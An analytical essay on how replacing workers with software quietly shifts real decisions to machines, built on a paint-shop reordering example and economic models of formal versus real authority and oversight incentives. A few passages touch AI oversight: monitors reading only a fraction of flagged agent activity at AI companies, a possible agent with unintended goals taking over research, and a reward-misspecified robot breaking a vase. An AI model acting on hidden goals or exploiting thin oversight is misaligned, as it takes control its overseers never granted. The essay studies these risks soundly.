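# Whether Removing Human Labour Silently Transfers Decisions to AI

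## What it means for a machine to gain autonomy nobody granted

When an organisation replaces workers with software, the software can end up making choices that the workers used to make, although nobody decided that it should. "Hidden autonomy transfer" describes this, but it is not an established technical term. Economists, engineers and lawyers have all dealt with parts of it, mostly under other names and with conflicting definitions.

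In a hypothetical paint shop, a stock clerk's entire job description is to order goods when they run low. The shop then replaces the clerk with reordering software. Each night the program checks the stock figures and, for any item below 40 units, orders enough from the supplier to bring the stock back up to 100.

The software now places the orders, but the clerk also made unlisted decisions, meaning choices that workers make in the course of a job although no task description mentions them. When the screen showed that 400 tins of white gloss had sold in a day, instead of the usual four, the clerk suspected a typing error and counted the tins on the shelf. If a delivery was late, the clerk phoned the supplier to find out why. The clerk sometimes held an order back for a week because roadworks were about to start outside the shop, and once refused to place an order because the price had tripled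 overnight.

Now the typing error happens again, and that night the software orders 400 tins of white gloss. Somebody used to judge whether the figure was believable. The software now places the order as if it were, though it has no beliefs about typing errors and didn't decide to trust the figure.

### The words for who decides

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), an international standard, defines a task as an "action required to achieve a specific goal". Placing an order is a task. A decision right, by contrast, is the recognised right to make a particular choice within an organisation. The clerk had the right to decide whether an order went out today or next week, even if only by custom.

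Formal authority is the right to decide, granted by a contract, law, job description or system permission. Real authority is effective control over the outcome, whoever holds the formal right. Aghion and Tirole (1997) drew this distinction for bosses and their subordinates in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, and it applies fairly well to software. For example, a shop manager may keep the formal right to stop any order while a program controls which orders the supplier gets. An override occurs when a person, such as the manager, replaces or cancels a choice the system made.

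Authority also attaches to particular actions. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) points out that someone may have permission to recommend an action but not to execute it, or to execute it but not to stop it. The reordering program has permission to place orders but not to judge whether stock figures are right. Yet placing an order based on a figure has the same effect as judging the figure to be right. Permission to act can therefore bring with it other choices that the person who granted it never considered.

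Effective autonomy is the extent to which a system makes consequential choices that no person is both able and likely to change in time. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026), a paper on supply chains, uses "autonomy" similarly, for how independently a system makes decisions in practice, and uses "authority" for which decisions it may make. A silent transfer is an increase in a system's effective autonomy that nobody entitled to grant it decided on or recorded.

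Other writers define "autonomy" differently. The ISO/IEC standard reserves the word for a system that can change its own goal or intended use without outside control. By that definition the reordering program has no autonomy, however many orders it sends without anyone seeing them. bidt's *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from a German research institute, observes that this contradicts several other definitions, in which people fix the goal beforehand and the system only works out how to reach it. For Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, autonomy is the extent to which developers design an AI agent to run without user involvement, which makes it a deliberate design choice. A shipping standard from ISO (2022) counts a ship's process as autonomous only if someone has designed and verified it to run without human assistance, so autonomy that nobody granted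 is impossible under that definition. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) concludes that the field has no standard way to classify or measure degrees of autonomy, and that seems right.

### Why a simple program is enough

Here, automation means carrying out a fixed rule, and autonomy means making choices that people left open. The reordering program looks like pure automation because its rule fits in one sentence and never changes, so it is unclear how it could make any such choice.

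A machine can gain autonomy nobody granted when its rule produces results for cases nobody decided. The rule "Below 40, order up to 100" produces an order every night the condition holds. Its author had ordinary sales in mind and never considered a figure with two extra zeros. Nobody decided what to do about such a figure, but the program still produces a result because it has no way to leave a case open.

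So a system needs very little intelligence to have a lot of effective autonomy. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can use only a calculator but has high autonomy if it runs in the background and processes large volumes of sums without supervision. What a system can affect matters more than how intelligent it is. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) note in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* that factory robots are often highly autonomous, but work within the factory and affect only the product in front of them. The reordering program, by contrast, spends the shop's money.

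The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act, exclude software that only follows fixed rules written by people. They also exclude trivial predictors, and one example they give is a store using an average to forecast how many items it will sell each day. The paint shop's program would almost certainly fall outside the Act, so a company that looked for silent transfers only among the systems the Act covers would miss it.

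Capability still matters, because a more capable system gets vaguer instructions. Chan and colleagues call this underspecification, the degree to which a system can reach a goal without being told how. An AI agent told to "keep the shop stocked" has to decide which supplier to use and what counts as stocked. Trumpler and colleagues describe a progression in which the system at first only executes tasks, then creates them, then breaks a goal into parts, and finally interprets the goal itself. Each step gives the system more choices, and fewer of them are ones a manager would think to write down.

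### The levels-of-automation scale

The best-known way to describe how much a machine does is the scale in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. It has ten levels, and they are easy to follow in terms of the paint shop:

- Level 1: the clerk does everything without help.
- Levels 2 to 4: the software offers a full list of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion.
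- Level 5: the software carries out its suggestion if the clerk approves.
- Level 6: the clerk has a limited time to veto the order before it goes out.
- Level 7: the software acts and then informs the clerk.
- Levels 8 and 9: the software acts and informs the clerk only on request, or only when its own program calls for it.
- Level 10: the software acts and ignores the clerk.

The model applies the scale separately to four kinds of function: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. A system can be highly automated in one and much less so in another. The shop's software, for example, might collect stock figures entirely by itself while a person approves each order. According to MITRE, an American research organisation, some aircraft operators recognise only three levels rather than ten, from flying by hand to leaving the autopilot and flight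 computer engaged.

The scale is useful for describing what designers intended, but less useful for finding a silent transfer, because the level in practice can differ from the level in the design document. Suppose the shop sets its program to level 5, and every morning the manager gets 200 proposed orders and clicks "approve all" within a couple of minutes. This is rubber-stamping, which means approving a proposal without the knowledge or effort needed to reject it. Nobody has changed the setting, but the program now works roughly as it would at level 7.

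*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that even a system that only offers options can acquire real authority when it selects the options and frames the trade-offs, although managers still give final approval. For example, a manager may choose among three suppliers after the program has already excluded a fourth.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from ExxonMobil, addresses part of this problem by scoring each system twice, once for what it can do and once for what the company allows it to do. It notes that human organisations already work this way, since an employee may be able to do a job alone and still need approval first. But neither score measures what the system decides in practice, which is what changes in a silent transfer. When the manager clicks "approve all", the program decides more, even though its abilities and permissions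 are the same.

### Where a removed worker's decisions go

A decision that a departing worker used to make can go to four places, though people often talk as if it could go only to the machine. For example, a definition from the US National Academies treats automation as a system that takes over a function from a human operator, and so stresses the change of control from human to machine.

The decisions may pass to another person. The supplier's phone calls now reach the shop manager, who deals with late deliveries. The new decision-maker may also be far away. A 2013 slide deck from GSAW, a workshop on satellite ground systems, repeats a 1990 remark by the psychologist James Reason that automation merely moves human error from the operator to designers, maintenance staff and supervisors. If errors move to those people, some of the choices behind them presumably do too, and there is a serious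 case that owners and engineers gain the most control.

The shop has a written rule that any order above £2,000 must wait for a manager. The software applies the rule, but a person decided in advance how to handle large orders.

**The software.** Nobody considered the mistyped figure, and the program's output settles what happens.

Automating a task can eliminate a decision without transferring it to the machine. For example, a clerk used to save up small orders and send them on Fridays to avoid postage. Electronic orders cost nothing to send, so there is no longer a decision about whether to hold them.

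A decision that has disappeared is easy to confuse with one that has passed to software. Suppose a shop's clerk sometimes delayed an order, and the software that replaced the clerk never does. The decision about delaying has disappeared only if delay no longer makes any difference. If roadworks still keep customers away and waiting a week would still save the shop money, the choice remains, and the program makes it every night by ordering immediately.

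When one worker leaves, their decisions can easily go to all four places at once, so the number of jobs an organisation has cut is a poor measure of how much control its software has gained.

### A four-part test

The claim that software has gained autonomy nobody granted comes down to four conditions, all of which have to hold:

1. People left a choice open.
2. The system settles it.
3. No person could and would have changed the result in time.
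4. Nobody entitled to authorise this did so.

An airbag shows why all four conditions are necessary. It fires without human control, and no driver could override it in the milliseconds available. But engineers with the authority to decide considered the crash beforehand and chose when the bag should fire, so no decision passed silently to the airbag.

The 400 tins of paint are a better candidate. The shop had no rule about implausible figures, and the program's order took effect without a step at which a person could have treated it as advice. Under the Commission's guidelines, once a system's recommendations are "automatically applied, they become decisions". If the order went out at two in the morning, the supplier loaded the van at six, and the manager arrived at eight, nobody could have changed it in time.

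If the manager had been awake, the answer would depend on the manager's position and habits. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), reviewers need adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* adds that they must be able to see the objections to a proposal and ask for further checks. Those conditions cover whether a person could have stepped in, but a manager with plenty of time and knowledge may still never look. Whether the manager would have stepped in is the hardest part of the test to apply, because it concerns something that did not happen. A lack of overrides doesn't settle it, since the manager may have checked every order and agreed with it.

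*Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) treats correctness and authority as separate questions, so a system may be certain about a decision, and even correct, without having the authority to make it. If the 400 tins had sold out by the weekend, the shop would have been lucky, but the order would still have been unauthorised.

Suppose the manager had signed a form saying that the software "handles reordering". The absurd figure would fall within the form's literal wording, but perhaps not within what the manager had agreed to. In *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the 'autonomy' of AI systems?*, the philosopher Prunkl describes Sarah, who is busy and asks her friend John to do the grocery shopping and choose what he likes. Sarah keeps her autonomy because she delegates voluntarily and with informed consent. The manager knew that the program would choose when to order and how much,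 and agreed to that. But the manager did not know that the clerk had been screening the figures, and so could not have agreed to end the screening. On this reading, a general mandate covers only the kinds of choice that its author knew about. Applying this test means establishing what a manager knew at the time, which can be difficult later.

None of this makes the software responsible for the paint. Chan and colleagues insist that attributing agency to a system does not shift moral responsibility away from people, and the same is true of attributing effective autonomy to it.

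### Silent to whom?

A change can be obvious to one group and invisible to another. In the paint shop, the sales assistants noticed within a week that nobody was counting the stock any more. The manager saw a report that all orders had gone out on time, and customers noticed only that the back room was full of white gloss. If the shop sold medicines, a regulator might still have a file naming the clerk as the person who checks unusual orders. Prunkl similarly argues that the principle that humans should choose which decisions to delegate to AI is ambiguous about which humans it means, and that operators, users and citizens would each need different safeguards.

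The test shows only whether someone entitled to authorise the change did so. In the shop, that person is the manager or the owner. Other people may have good reason to object if the owner explicitly approved a change without telling anyone else, but their complaint is about secrecy or consent and needs a different remedy.

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) describe a real case of this kind in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. The leading AI companies are handing AI research, and the review of it, to AI agents. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. The companies' leaders chose this and their staff can see it happening, but policymakers depend on voluntary, sporadic disclosures in which each company uses its own measures. The change is therefore close to silent for policymakers, though mostly not for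 the companies, where people still make the major decisions about whether to go ahead with a release. But Pistillo and colleagues also see a significant chance that a company will eventually and unknowingly hand control of its research to an agent with goals its developers never intended. Its leaders would then have authorised the delegation without knowing what they had delegated to, and the transfer would be silent to them as well.

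## How control moves while the right to decide stays put

A manager can keep every formal right and still lose control of what gets decided. Aghion and Tirole used a small mathematical model to explain how this happens between bosses and subordinates, and the model needs only a few changes to cover software. In it, control depends largely on who knows enough to make a choice, so control can move when a boss gets busier, even if nobody rewrites a job description.

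### Why a boss who hasn't checked says yes

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss (the "principal") and a subordinate (the "agent") have to pick one project from several that look alike, at least one of which would be a disaster. Both investigate. The boss has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the subordinate has probability e. More effort raises each probability, but effort is a burden.

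The boss has the formal right to choose, and three things can happen:

- The boss knows what the projects are worth and picks the best one, which is worth B.
- Only the subordinate knows. The subordinate proposes a personal favourite, and the boss approves it.
- Neither knows, and they do nothing.

A boss who doesn't know what the projects are worth does best to approve the subordinate's favourite. Picking blindly could land on the disastrous project and refusing earns nothing, while the subordinate's favourite is worth αB on average, where B is the value of the boss's own best choice. The number α, called congruence, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the subordinate's favourite serves the boss. At α = 0.8, the favourite is worth 80% as much on average as the boss's best choice.

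The boss's expected payoff is therefore EB + (1 − E)eαB, less the cost of checking. The first term covers the cases the boss understands. The second covers those in which the boss approves the subordinate's proposal without understanding it, which happens with probability (1 − E)e and gives the subordinate real authority. The boss's formal right is the same whatever E is, but as E falls from 1 to 0, the boss goes from having full control to only signing off on what the subordinate proposes.

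### Nine regions, one supervisor

Suppose the paint shop belongs to a chain with nine regions. Software drafts every order, and each region has a supervisor who must approve the drafts. Each region has 100 orders a day, and its supervisor has time to check 90 of them, so E = 0.9. The software finds a usable order 95% of the time (e = 0.95). The best possible order is worth 100 points to the chain (B = 100), and a draft that nobody checks is worth 80 on average (α = 0.8).

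With these made-up numbers, the average order is worth 90 + 0.1 × 0.95 × 80 = 97.6 points before any deduction for checking. The software settles 0.1 × 0.95 = 9.5% of orders.

The chain is happy with the software and dismisses eight of the nine supervisors. The remaining supervisor now has to approve all 900 orders a day but can still check only 90, so E falls to 0.1. The software settles 85.5% of orders, and the average order is worth 78.4 points.

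| Orders per supervisor per day | Share checked (E) | Share the software settles | Value per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 9.5% | 97.6 |
| 300 | 0.3 | 66.5% | 83.2 |
| 900 | 0.1 | 85.5% | 78.4 |
| 9,000 | 0.01 | 94.1% | 76.2 |

An unchecked order is worth 0.95 × 80 = 76 points, so the value never falls below that. Checking the order raises its value to 100, a gain of 24.

Software now settles 85.5% of the orders, although nobody decided that it should. The owner decided only to dismiss eight people, and the unchanged rules still require a supervisor to approve every order.

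The dismissals may even have been profitable. The chain loses 720 checks a day at 24 points each, or 17,280 points. If the best order earns £10, each point is worth 10p and the loss is £1,728 a day, or £216 per dismissed supervisor. If a supervisor costs more than £216 a day, the chain makes money from the dismissals, even though it handed over control by accident.

The example assumes that a check reveals either everything or nothing, that the supervisor picks orders to check at random, which a sensible supervisor would not do, and that the supervisor has a fixed quota of checks. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the boss instead keeps investigating until the gain no longer justifies a little more effort. The gain from a check is (1 − αe)B, which is 24 points in the example. If better software raised e to 0.99 and α to 0.95, that gain would fall to about 6 points, and even a supervisor with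 plenty of time would have less reason to check. So control can also move because the software improves, even if no one loses a job.

A more serious simplification is the assumption that a subordinate's proposal never loses the boss money, when 400 unwanted tins of white gloss clearly would. But only a very large loss would change the supervisor's best move. Suppose one draft in a hundred is harmful and the rest are worth 80 points on average. Approving drafts unread still beats refusing them unread unless the harmful one loses more than 7,920 points, about 79 times what the best order earns. Aghion and Tirole mention in a footnote that a boss who knows nothing can still refuse to approve anything until the subordinate provides evidence that rules out the harmful project. The paint chain, for example, could require a fresh stock count before approving any large order.

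### Which pressures grow when people leave

Aghion and Tirole list six things that increase a subordinate's real authority: overload, urgency, reputation, lenient rules, performance measurement and having several superiors. They were writing about human subordinates, so not all six apply to software.

Overload carries over best to software. It grows with the span of control, the number of workers, systems or decisions one supervisor answers for. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a well-run firm always overloads its bosses. If everyone's behaviour stayed the same, the last subordinate hired would lose the firm money. But a boss who is too busy to interfere gives all the subordinates a reason to look for good projects. A boss with fewer subordinates could choose not to interfere, they note, but couldn't credibly commit to it. Software doesn't provide this benefit, because a reordering program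 works the same way however busy its supervisor is. The firm therefore loses control and gains only the saved wages.

AI can also widen spans by making layers of management unnecessary. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) shows that under certain conditions the cheapest organisation has fewer layers once AI is available. If the organisation keeps the same capacity to do the work, its average span has to widen. For example, 1,000 workers under three layers of managers need a span of 10 at each level, and under two layers they need about 32. The paper leaves out how the firm divides decision rights between people and AI. But if a manager's time is fixed, tripling the span leaves each subordinate with about a third of the attention, and Aghion and Tirole's formula can then be used to work out who gains control.

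More accurate systems don't necessarily make up for this. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications because developers now use AI. Better screening halves the agency's error rate, but harmful approvals still rise by half. Handing the checks to another AI doesn't remove the limit either, because a person who is accountable for the result must then verify that AI's work. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that the speed and volume of AI agents' actions already exceed the legally responsible person's span of control, and that this strains accountability even with one person and one agent. How wide a span is safe is still an open question. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says it depends on the goal, the field, and how many agents an expert can watch without excessive fatigue or too many errors.

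Urgency matters for software too. In Aghion and Tirole's version, a proposal has value only for a limited time, and the firm earns nothing from it while the boss investigates. If we ignore interest and assume the boss is equally likely to find the answer in any minute, the boss should approve without looking when the proposal's lifetime, divided by the average investigation time, is less than α/(1 − α). At α = 0.8 this limit is 4, so a supervisor who needs an average of one hour per order should approve, unread, any order that loses its value within four hours. At α = 0.95 the limit is 19 hours. Removing people tends to shorten these lifetimes because the next step no longer has to wait for someone to arrive in the morning.

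Lenient rules appear only in the paper's abstract. The closest arrangement it analyses is "contingent delegation", in which the subordinate goes ahead without approval and the boss can stop the project later, at some loss. The boss steps in only when carrying on would lose more than stopping. Dismissing workers probably increases the loss from stopping. If nobody is left who can place orders by hand, switching off the software means empty shelves, so a supervisor will put up with many bad orders before doing that.

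Performance measurement shifts control through pay. When results are easy to measure, the firm can pay the subordinate a share of them. The subordinate then works harder, and the boss, who keeps less of the profit, has less reason to check the work. Aghion and Tirole use this to explain why General Electric's head office in the 1980s left its mature businesses to run under strict budgets and bonuses but stayed closely involved in aerospace and medical equipment. The mechanism doesn't apply directly to software, which earns no bonus, but a manager whose dashboard shows that 99% of orders arrived on time probably has less reason to check individual orders.

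Removing labour should weaken the other two factors. A boss may build a reputation for interfering only in important matters to keep subordinates motivated, but software doesn't need motivating. When there are several superiors, each can leave the checking to the others, and a subordinate can sometimes play them off against each other. Cutting staff usually leaves fewer superiors, although a program overseen by operations, the IT department and an outside supplier may have more than the clerk it replaced.

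### When the person has the right and the AI has the answer

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model so that the person is an employee working alongside an AI, rather than the boss. The AI is aligned with the firm and, with probability E, finds the best project for the firm without any effort. The employee has personal preferences and must make an effort to learn anything. The firm decides in advance whether the employee or the AI gets the final say.

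Suppose the firm gives the employee the right to decide. An employee who has done the work picks a personal favourite, worth b to them. An employee who hasn't can fall back on the AI's proposal, which exists with probability E and is worth βb to them, where β measures how much the employee likes what is best for the firm. A good AI therefore makes effort less worthwhile. The employee works until the marginal cost of effort, g′(e), equals (1 − βE)b. If effort costs g(e) = e²/2 and b = 1, the employee's effort is 1 − βE.

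Suppose the AI has E = 0.8. If β = 1, the employee is just as happy with the firm's favourite project and makes an effort of only 0.2. The AI's proposal goes through when the AI has one and the employee has found nothing, which happens in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases. The employee decides in 20%, and in the other 16% nobody has an answer. If β = 0.5, the employee has the same formal right to decide, but effort rises to 0.6 and the AI's proposal goes through in only 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of cases.

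Under these assumptions, the AI's share is βE², so it grows with the square of the AI's ability. At β = 1, doubling E from 0.4 to 0.8 raises the share from 16% to 64%, because the AI has an answer more often and the employee looks less often. The assumptions also imply that the employees who most share the firm's aims give up the most control, which should concern any firm that relies on loyal staff to monitor its software.

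If the AI has the final say instead, the employee's effort is 1 − E, or 0.2. At β = 1, the employee makes the same effort with the final say as without it, which Athey and colleagues call falling "asleep at the wheel".

The firm may not gain much from the AI either. Suppose the employee's favourite project is worth 80 to the firm and the best one 100. With no AI, the employee makes full effort and the firm gets 80. With the AI at E = 0.8 and β = 1, it gets 0.2 × 80 + 0.64 × 100, which is also 80. Athey and colleagues conclude that a firm may do better with an AI less reliable than the best one available. It may even prefer one biased towards projects its employees dislike, since they will work harder to avoid those. The firm in their model anticipates how employees will respond. A firm that doesn't will install an upgrade, leave everyone's right to decide unchanged, and end up with the AI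 settling far more decisions than before.

### Why vigilance gets harder to buy

A firm could pay people to stay alert, but this costs more as the AI improves. When errors are rare, a reviewer spends nearly all their time confirming correct answers, so the firm has to pay a lot to make checking worthwhile. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox, and Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their argument.

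Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability p, and the reviewer earns R for every correct result. Effort e catches an error with probability e, and the reviewer finds it as burdensome as losing e²/2 in pay. The reviewer then does best by choosing an effort of pR. To get an effort of 0.5, the firm must set R at 5 when the AI errs one time in ten, at 50 when it errs one time in a hundred, and at 500 when it errs one time in a thousand. More elaborate pay schemes can slow this growth, but none can stop it as long as pay depends only on accuracy.

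Their remedy is for the firm to make the AI give wrong answers on a small share of tasks and pay a bonus for catching them. In the same example, planting errors in one task out of twenty and paying a bonus of 10 gives an effort of 0.5, however good the AI is. This seems sound, but the firm has to know the right answer to each planted task, so it can plant a typing error in the stock figures but not a kind of mistake that nobody has thought of.

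Some firms may stop wanting careful work at all. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, assume that AI makes passable work much easier and excellent work only slightly easier. Suppose careful work always succeeds and takes 10 units of effort, measured in the same units as pay, while careless work succeeds 80% of the time and takes 6. To make care worthwhile for the worker, the firm must pay (10 − 6)/(1 − 0.8) = 20 for a success. An AI tool then cuts the effort to 9 and 2. Both kinds of work are now easier, but the payment needed for care has risen to 35. The firm may decide not to pay that and instead redesign the job around passable work, with less discretion and less verification. This can give software more control without the firm ever deciding that it should have it.

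Even a worker who cares only about results may stop checking an AI's work. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker with fixed hours who sets up projects, lets an AI attempt them and decides how long to review each one. If setting up a project takes one unit of time and a unit of review repairs about 63% of failures, the worker gets the most done by skipping review entirely once the AI succeeds half the time, because starting a new project is then a better use of time than repairing an old one. Qi and Wang call this the "AGI regime", after artificial general intelligence, although the AI may still fail half the time. The result assumes that a failure does no harm beyond the loss of the project itself, which wouldn't hold for a hospital.

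The harm in their model comes from overrating the AI. If the AI succeeds 29% of the time but the worker believes it succeeds 50% of the time, the worker stops reviewing its work and completes about 29 successful projects per 100 units of time. The worker would complete 38 with a correct belief and 32 without AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts similar incentives across the economy, with firms finding it rational to deploy unverified work while a shrinking group of people is accountable for the results.

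### How well software fits

These are models, and there is less evidence on who actually decides. In *From Automation to Augmentation*, Espinal Maya (2026) reviewed 120 papers on human-centred workplaces and found only 14 that dealt directly with how firms allocate decision authority. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they checked an AI's work less when they were short of time, trusted the AI or thought little was at stake, which gives some support to the assumption about effort.

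Software also differs from the subordinate Aghion and Tirole describe, who proposes a worse project because it brings perks or helps a career. A reordering program gains nothing from an order. Its α can still be below 1 because its data are wrong or somebody specified its objective badly, for example by telling it never to run out of stock in a shop that is short of cash. *Intelligent AI Delegation* observes that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but expects this to change once agents act for many different people and organisations. If the paint chain let a supplier's agent draft its orders, α would mean much the same as it did in Aghion and Tirole's 1997 model.

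The arithmetic is the same whatever the reason for a low α, but the risks differ. A hundred clerks rarely make the same mistake on the same night, whereas a faulty rule can spoil all 810 unchecked orders. An average such as α = 0.8 does not show this difference. On the other hand, if one check exposes the faulty rule, a single repair can fix all the orders, which is rarely possible with clerks' mistakes.

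Control may also move more than the model predicts. Aghion and Tirole's informed boss sees every possible project, but a supervisor who checks a draft by reading the software's own summary does not. The point *Behavioural feasible set* makes about systems that select the options therefore applies even to the 90 orders the supervisor checks.

Rubber-stamping can still be reasonable. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. They also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people. Showing those people the AI's prediction added almost no benefit.

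The paint chain could do something similar. Suppose α = 0.8 because four drafts in five are perfect and one in five is worthless. If the software could reliably flag its doubtful drafts, the supervisor could use all 90 checks on worthless ones. The average order would then be worth 86 points instead of 78.4, though the software would still settle 85% of orders. So the share of decisions that software settles is a poor guide to how much harm it does.

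This differs from a silent transfer because somebody chose it. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes making the choice explicit as a weight between 0 and 1, which determines how far the organisation follows the AI instead of an independently validated process. The organisation adjusts the weight as it gathers evidence about the AI. Firms may be least likely to set an explicit weight where it matters most. *AI as Strategist* argues that an AI needs the least formal authority where its analysis is strongest. If people follow it there anyway, firms have little reason to record that it makes the decisions.

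## The decisions that no task list mentions

A supervisor who has to approve 900 orders a day can't read them all, but at least knows they need approval. Unlisted decisions are harder to control, because the firm can't ask anyone to approve them and probably won't notice when people stop making them.

Firms tend to plan automation from lists of tasks, and researchers often study it the same way. For example, *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) assesses which of their tasks American workers want AI agents to automate or help with. This is a sensible way to learn about tasks, but it misses the clerk's habit of counting the tins when a sales figure looked wrong, which was never on the list.

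### Why no contract is complete

A complete contingent contract sets out what each side must do in every possible situation. Economists have accepted for decades that such a contract is usually impossible to write. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The promise doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten, even though it sounds complete.

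Most of the reasons they list apply to the clerk's job too. Nobody can imagine every situation in advance. Writing down even the foreseeable ones takes time, and a paint shop wouldn't pay a lawyer to draft a clause about roadworks. Some instructions, such as "order less when local builders seem gloomy", are too vague to enforce. And sometimes people leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later.

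In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart treated ownership as the right to make every decision about an asset that no contract has assigned to someone else. By that reasoning, the owner of the paint shop always had the right to decide what to do about a mistyped stock figure. The owner still has that right after the clerk has gone, but it is of little use if the owner doesn't know there is a decision to make.

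Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the same idea to AI. A designer gives a system a reward function, a formula that scores its behaviour but covers only the situations the designer thought of. They describe errors in such formulas as "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Their main example is a robot that earns its reward by carrying boxes across a room. When a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because the formula gives no weight to vases. A person hired on the same terms would walk around the vase. The written agreement doesn't mention vases either, but law, custom and conscience add implied terms to it, and the worker knows that breaking things has consequences.

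Adding a rule against breaking vases wouldn't solve the problem. If the boxes hold medical equipment that injured patients need urgently, the vase hardly matters, unless the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore suspect that a good solution needs systems that can consult the norms around them, as a worker does. Current language models have learned many of these norms from human writing, and most would probably steer around the vase. That brings them closer to the worker, but a model that has learned general customs may still have no information about the roadworks outside this particular shop.

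Leaving a consideration out of an objective that weighs several has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, so the gap doesn't leave a question open for someone to answer, as a gap in a contract does.

For example, suppose the paint shop can buy the same order from one supplier for £300 or from another for £290. The clerk always used the first, because it lets the shop pay late in bad months, a favour worth about £30 an order. Software that minimises price would switch to the second supplier even to save a penny. Here the shop would save £10 on the price but lose the £30 favour, leaving it about £20 worse off. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on work by Holmström and Milgrom, who showed that strong rewards for what a firm can measure may damage what it can't, and that weaker rewards are sometimes better. The shop could follow this advice by letting the software change suppliers only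 for savings above £50, but somebody would first have to suspect that the old supplier was worth something extra.

### How workers fill the gaps

Asking the clerk to write everything down before the last day would help, but probably not enough. Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell, and later writers have called this tacit knowledge. A clerk may spot a wrong figure at a glance without being able to give a rule for it, and when asked how the job works may say only "I order things when they run low", which is already in the job description.

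Workers also use discretion when they apply rules. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky studied teachers, police officers and welfare staff. These workers have more cases than they have time for, and their rules are often vague or in conflict, so they develop routines and shortcuts. Lipsky argued that these effectively become the policy the public receives. For example, if a law requires claimants to report a change in income "promptly" but sets no deadline, a benefits officer has to decide whether nine days is prompt for someone whose parent has just died.

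An officer with discretion may forgive one claimant and be strict with another who is less likeable. Software that applies "promptly" as seven days for everybody removes both the favouritism and the mercy, and some people will reasonably prefer that. But it is a choice about how to treat the bereaved, and a programmer who needed a number for the field may have made it without knowing.

Work-to-rule protests, in which workers follow their written instructions exactly and do nothing more, are the clearest evidence of how much workers add. If the instructions were complete, nobody would notice the protest. James C. Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), describes Paris taxi drivers who brought traffic to a standstill by obeying every regulation in the traffic code. In a long dispute at Caterpillar, the American heavy machinery maker, workers gave up the quicker methods they had worked out themselves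 and went back to the engineers' official procedures, knowing that this would slow the work and lower its quality.

The output lost in such a dispute roughly measures the unlisted decisions in a job, though it probably overstates them, since angry workers will pick the most obstructive reading of a rule. Still, software that follows fixed rules is in effect always working to rule, and it works much faster than people do. When taxi drivers work to rule, traffic stops and everyone knows something is missing, but the reordering program keeps sending orders, so the shop gets no such warning.

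### One gap, before and after

Sometimes the paint shop's supplier runs out of an item and offers a similar one. The clerk used to accept substitutes for white undercoat but never for tinted masonry paint, because a customer who has painted half a house needs the other half to match. Nobody had told the clerk to do this, and nobody else knew about it.

The new software has a setting called "accept substitutes", which is on by default. The manager sets up the software from the clerk's job description, which doesn't mention substitutes, and leaves the setting on. In March the supplier runs out of the shade Sandstone, and the software accepts a near match. The right number of tins arrives on time, and the manager's report shows a complete order. Three weeks later, a customer's house has been painted in two shades that don't quite match.

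The manager could have changed the setting but didn't see it as a decision. The company that wrote the software set the default. If someone there thought about matching colours and decided that most shops would rather have full shelves, then control passed to the company. But if the setting is on only because the programmer had to pick something, then no person decided the question and the program determined the outcome.

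A more capable agent may have no setting for this. If the manager tells it to keep the shelves full as cheaply as possible, it will accept the substitute because that serves the goal, and nobody can find the choice by looking through a menu. In either case, the records show that an order was placed and paint was supplied, but not that there was an alternative, so an auditor who reads them later has nothing to question. Gaps in instructions can also do damage much faster, as with an automated sell order in 2010 that ignored price and time.

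### Refusal as a check

Most unlisted decisions are about how to carry out an instruction, but the clerk who refused to pay the tripled price decided not to carry it out at all. Few job descriptions mention refusal. Employers often dislike it, though they depend on it whenever an instruction turns out to be illegal or stupid.

Workers whose judgement is needed also tend to have the power to refuse. *What LLMs mean for "Agency"* (Snow, 2025) describes a government ship-repair yard in eighteenth-century Antigua that ran on slave labour. The slaveholders needed the enslaved workers to judge how to caulk a hull and replace rotten planks. The workers used their autonomy to help people who had escaped from plantations join the Royal Navy, and the island's government admitted it never managed to stop them.

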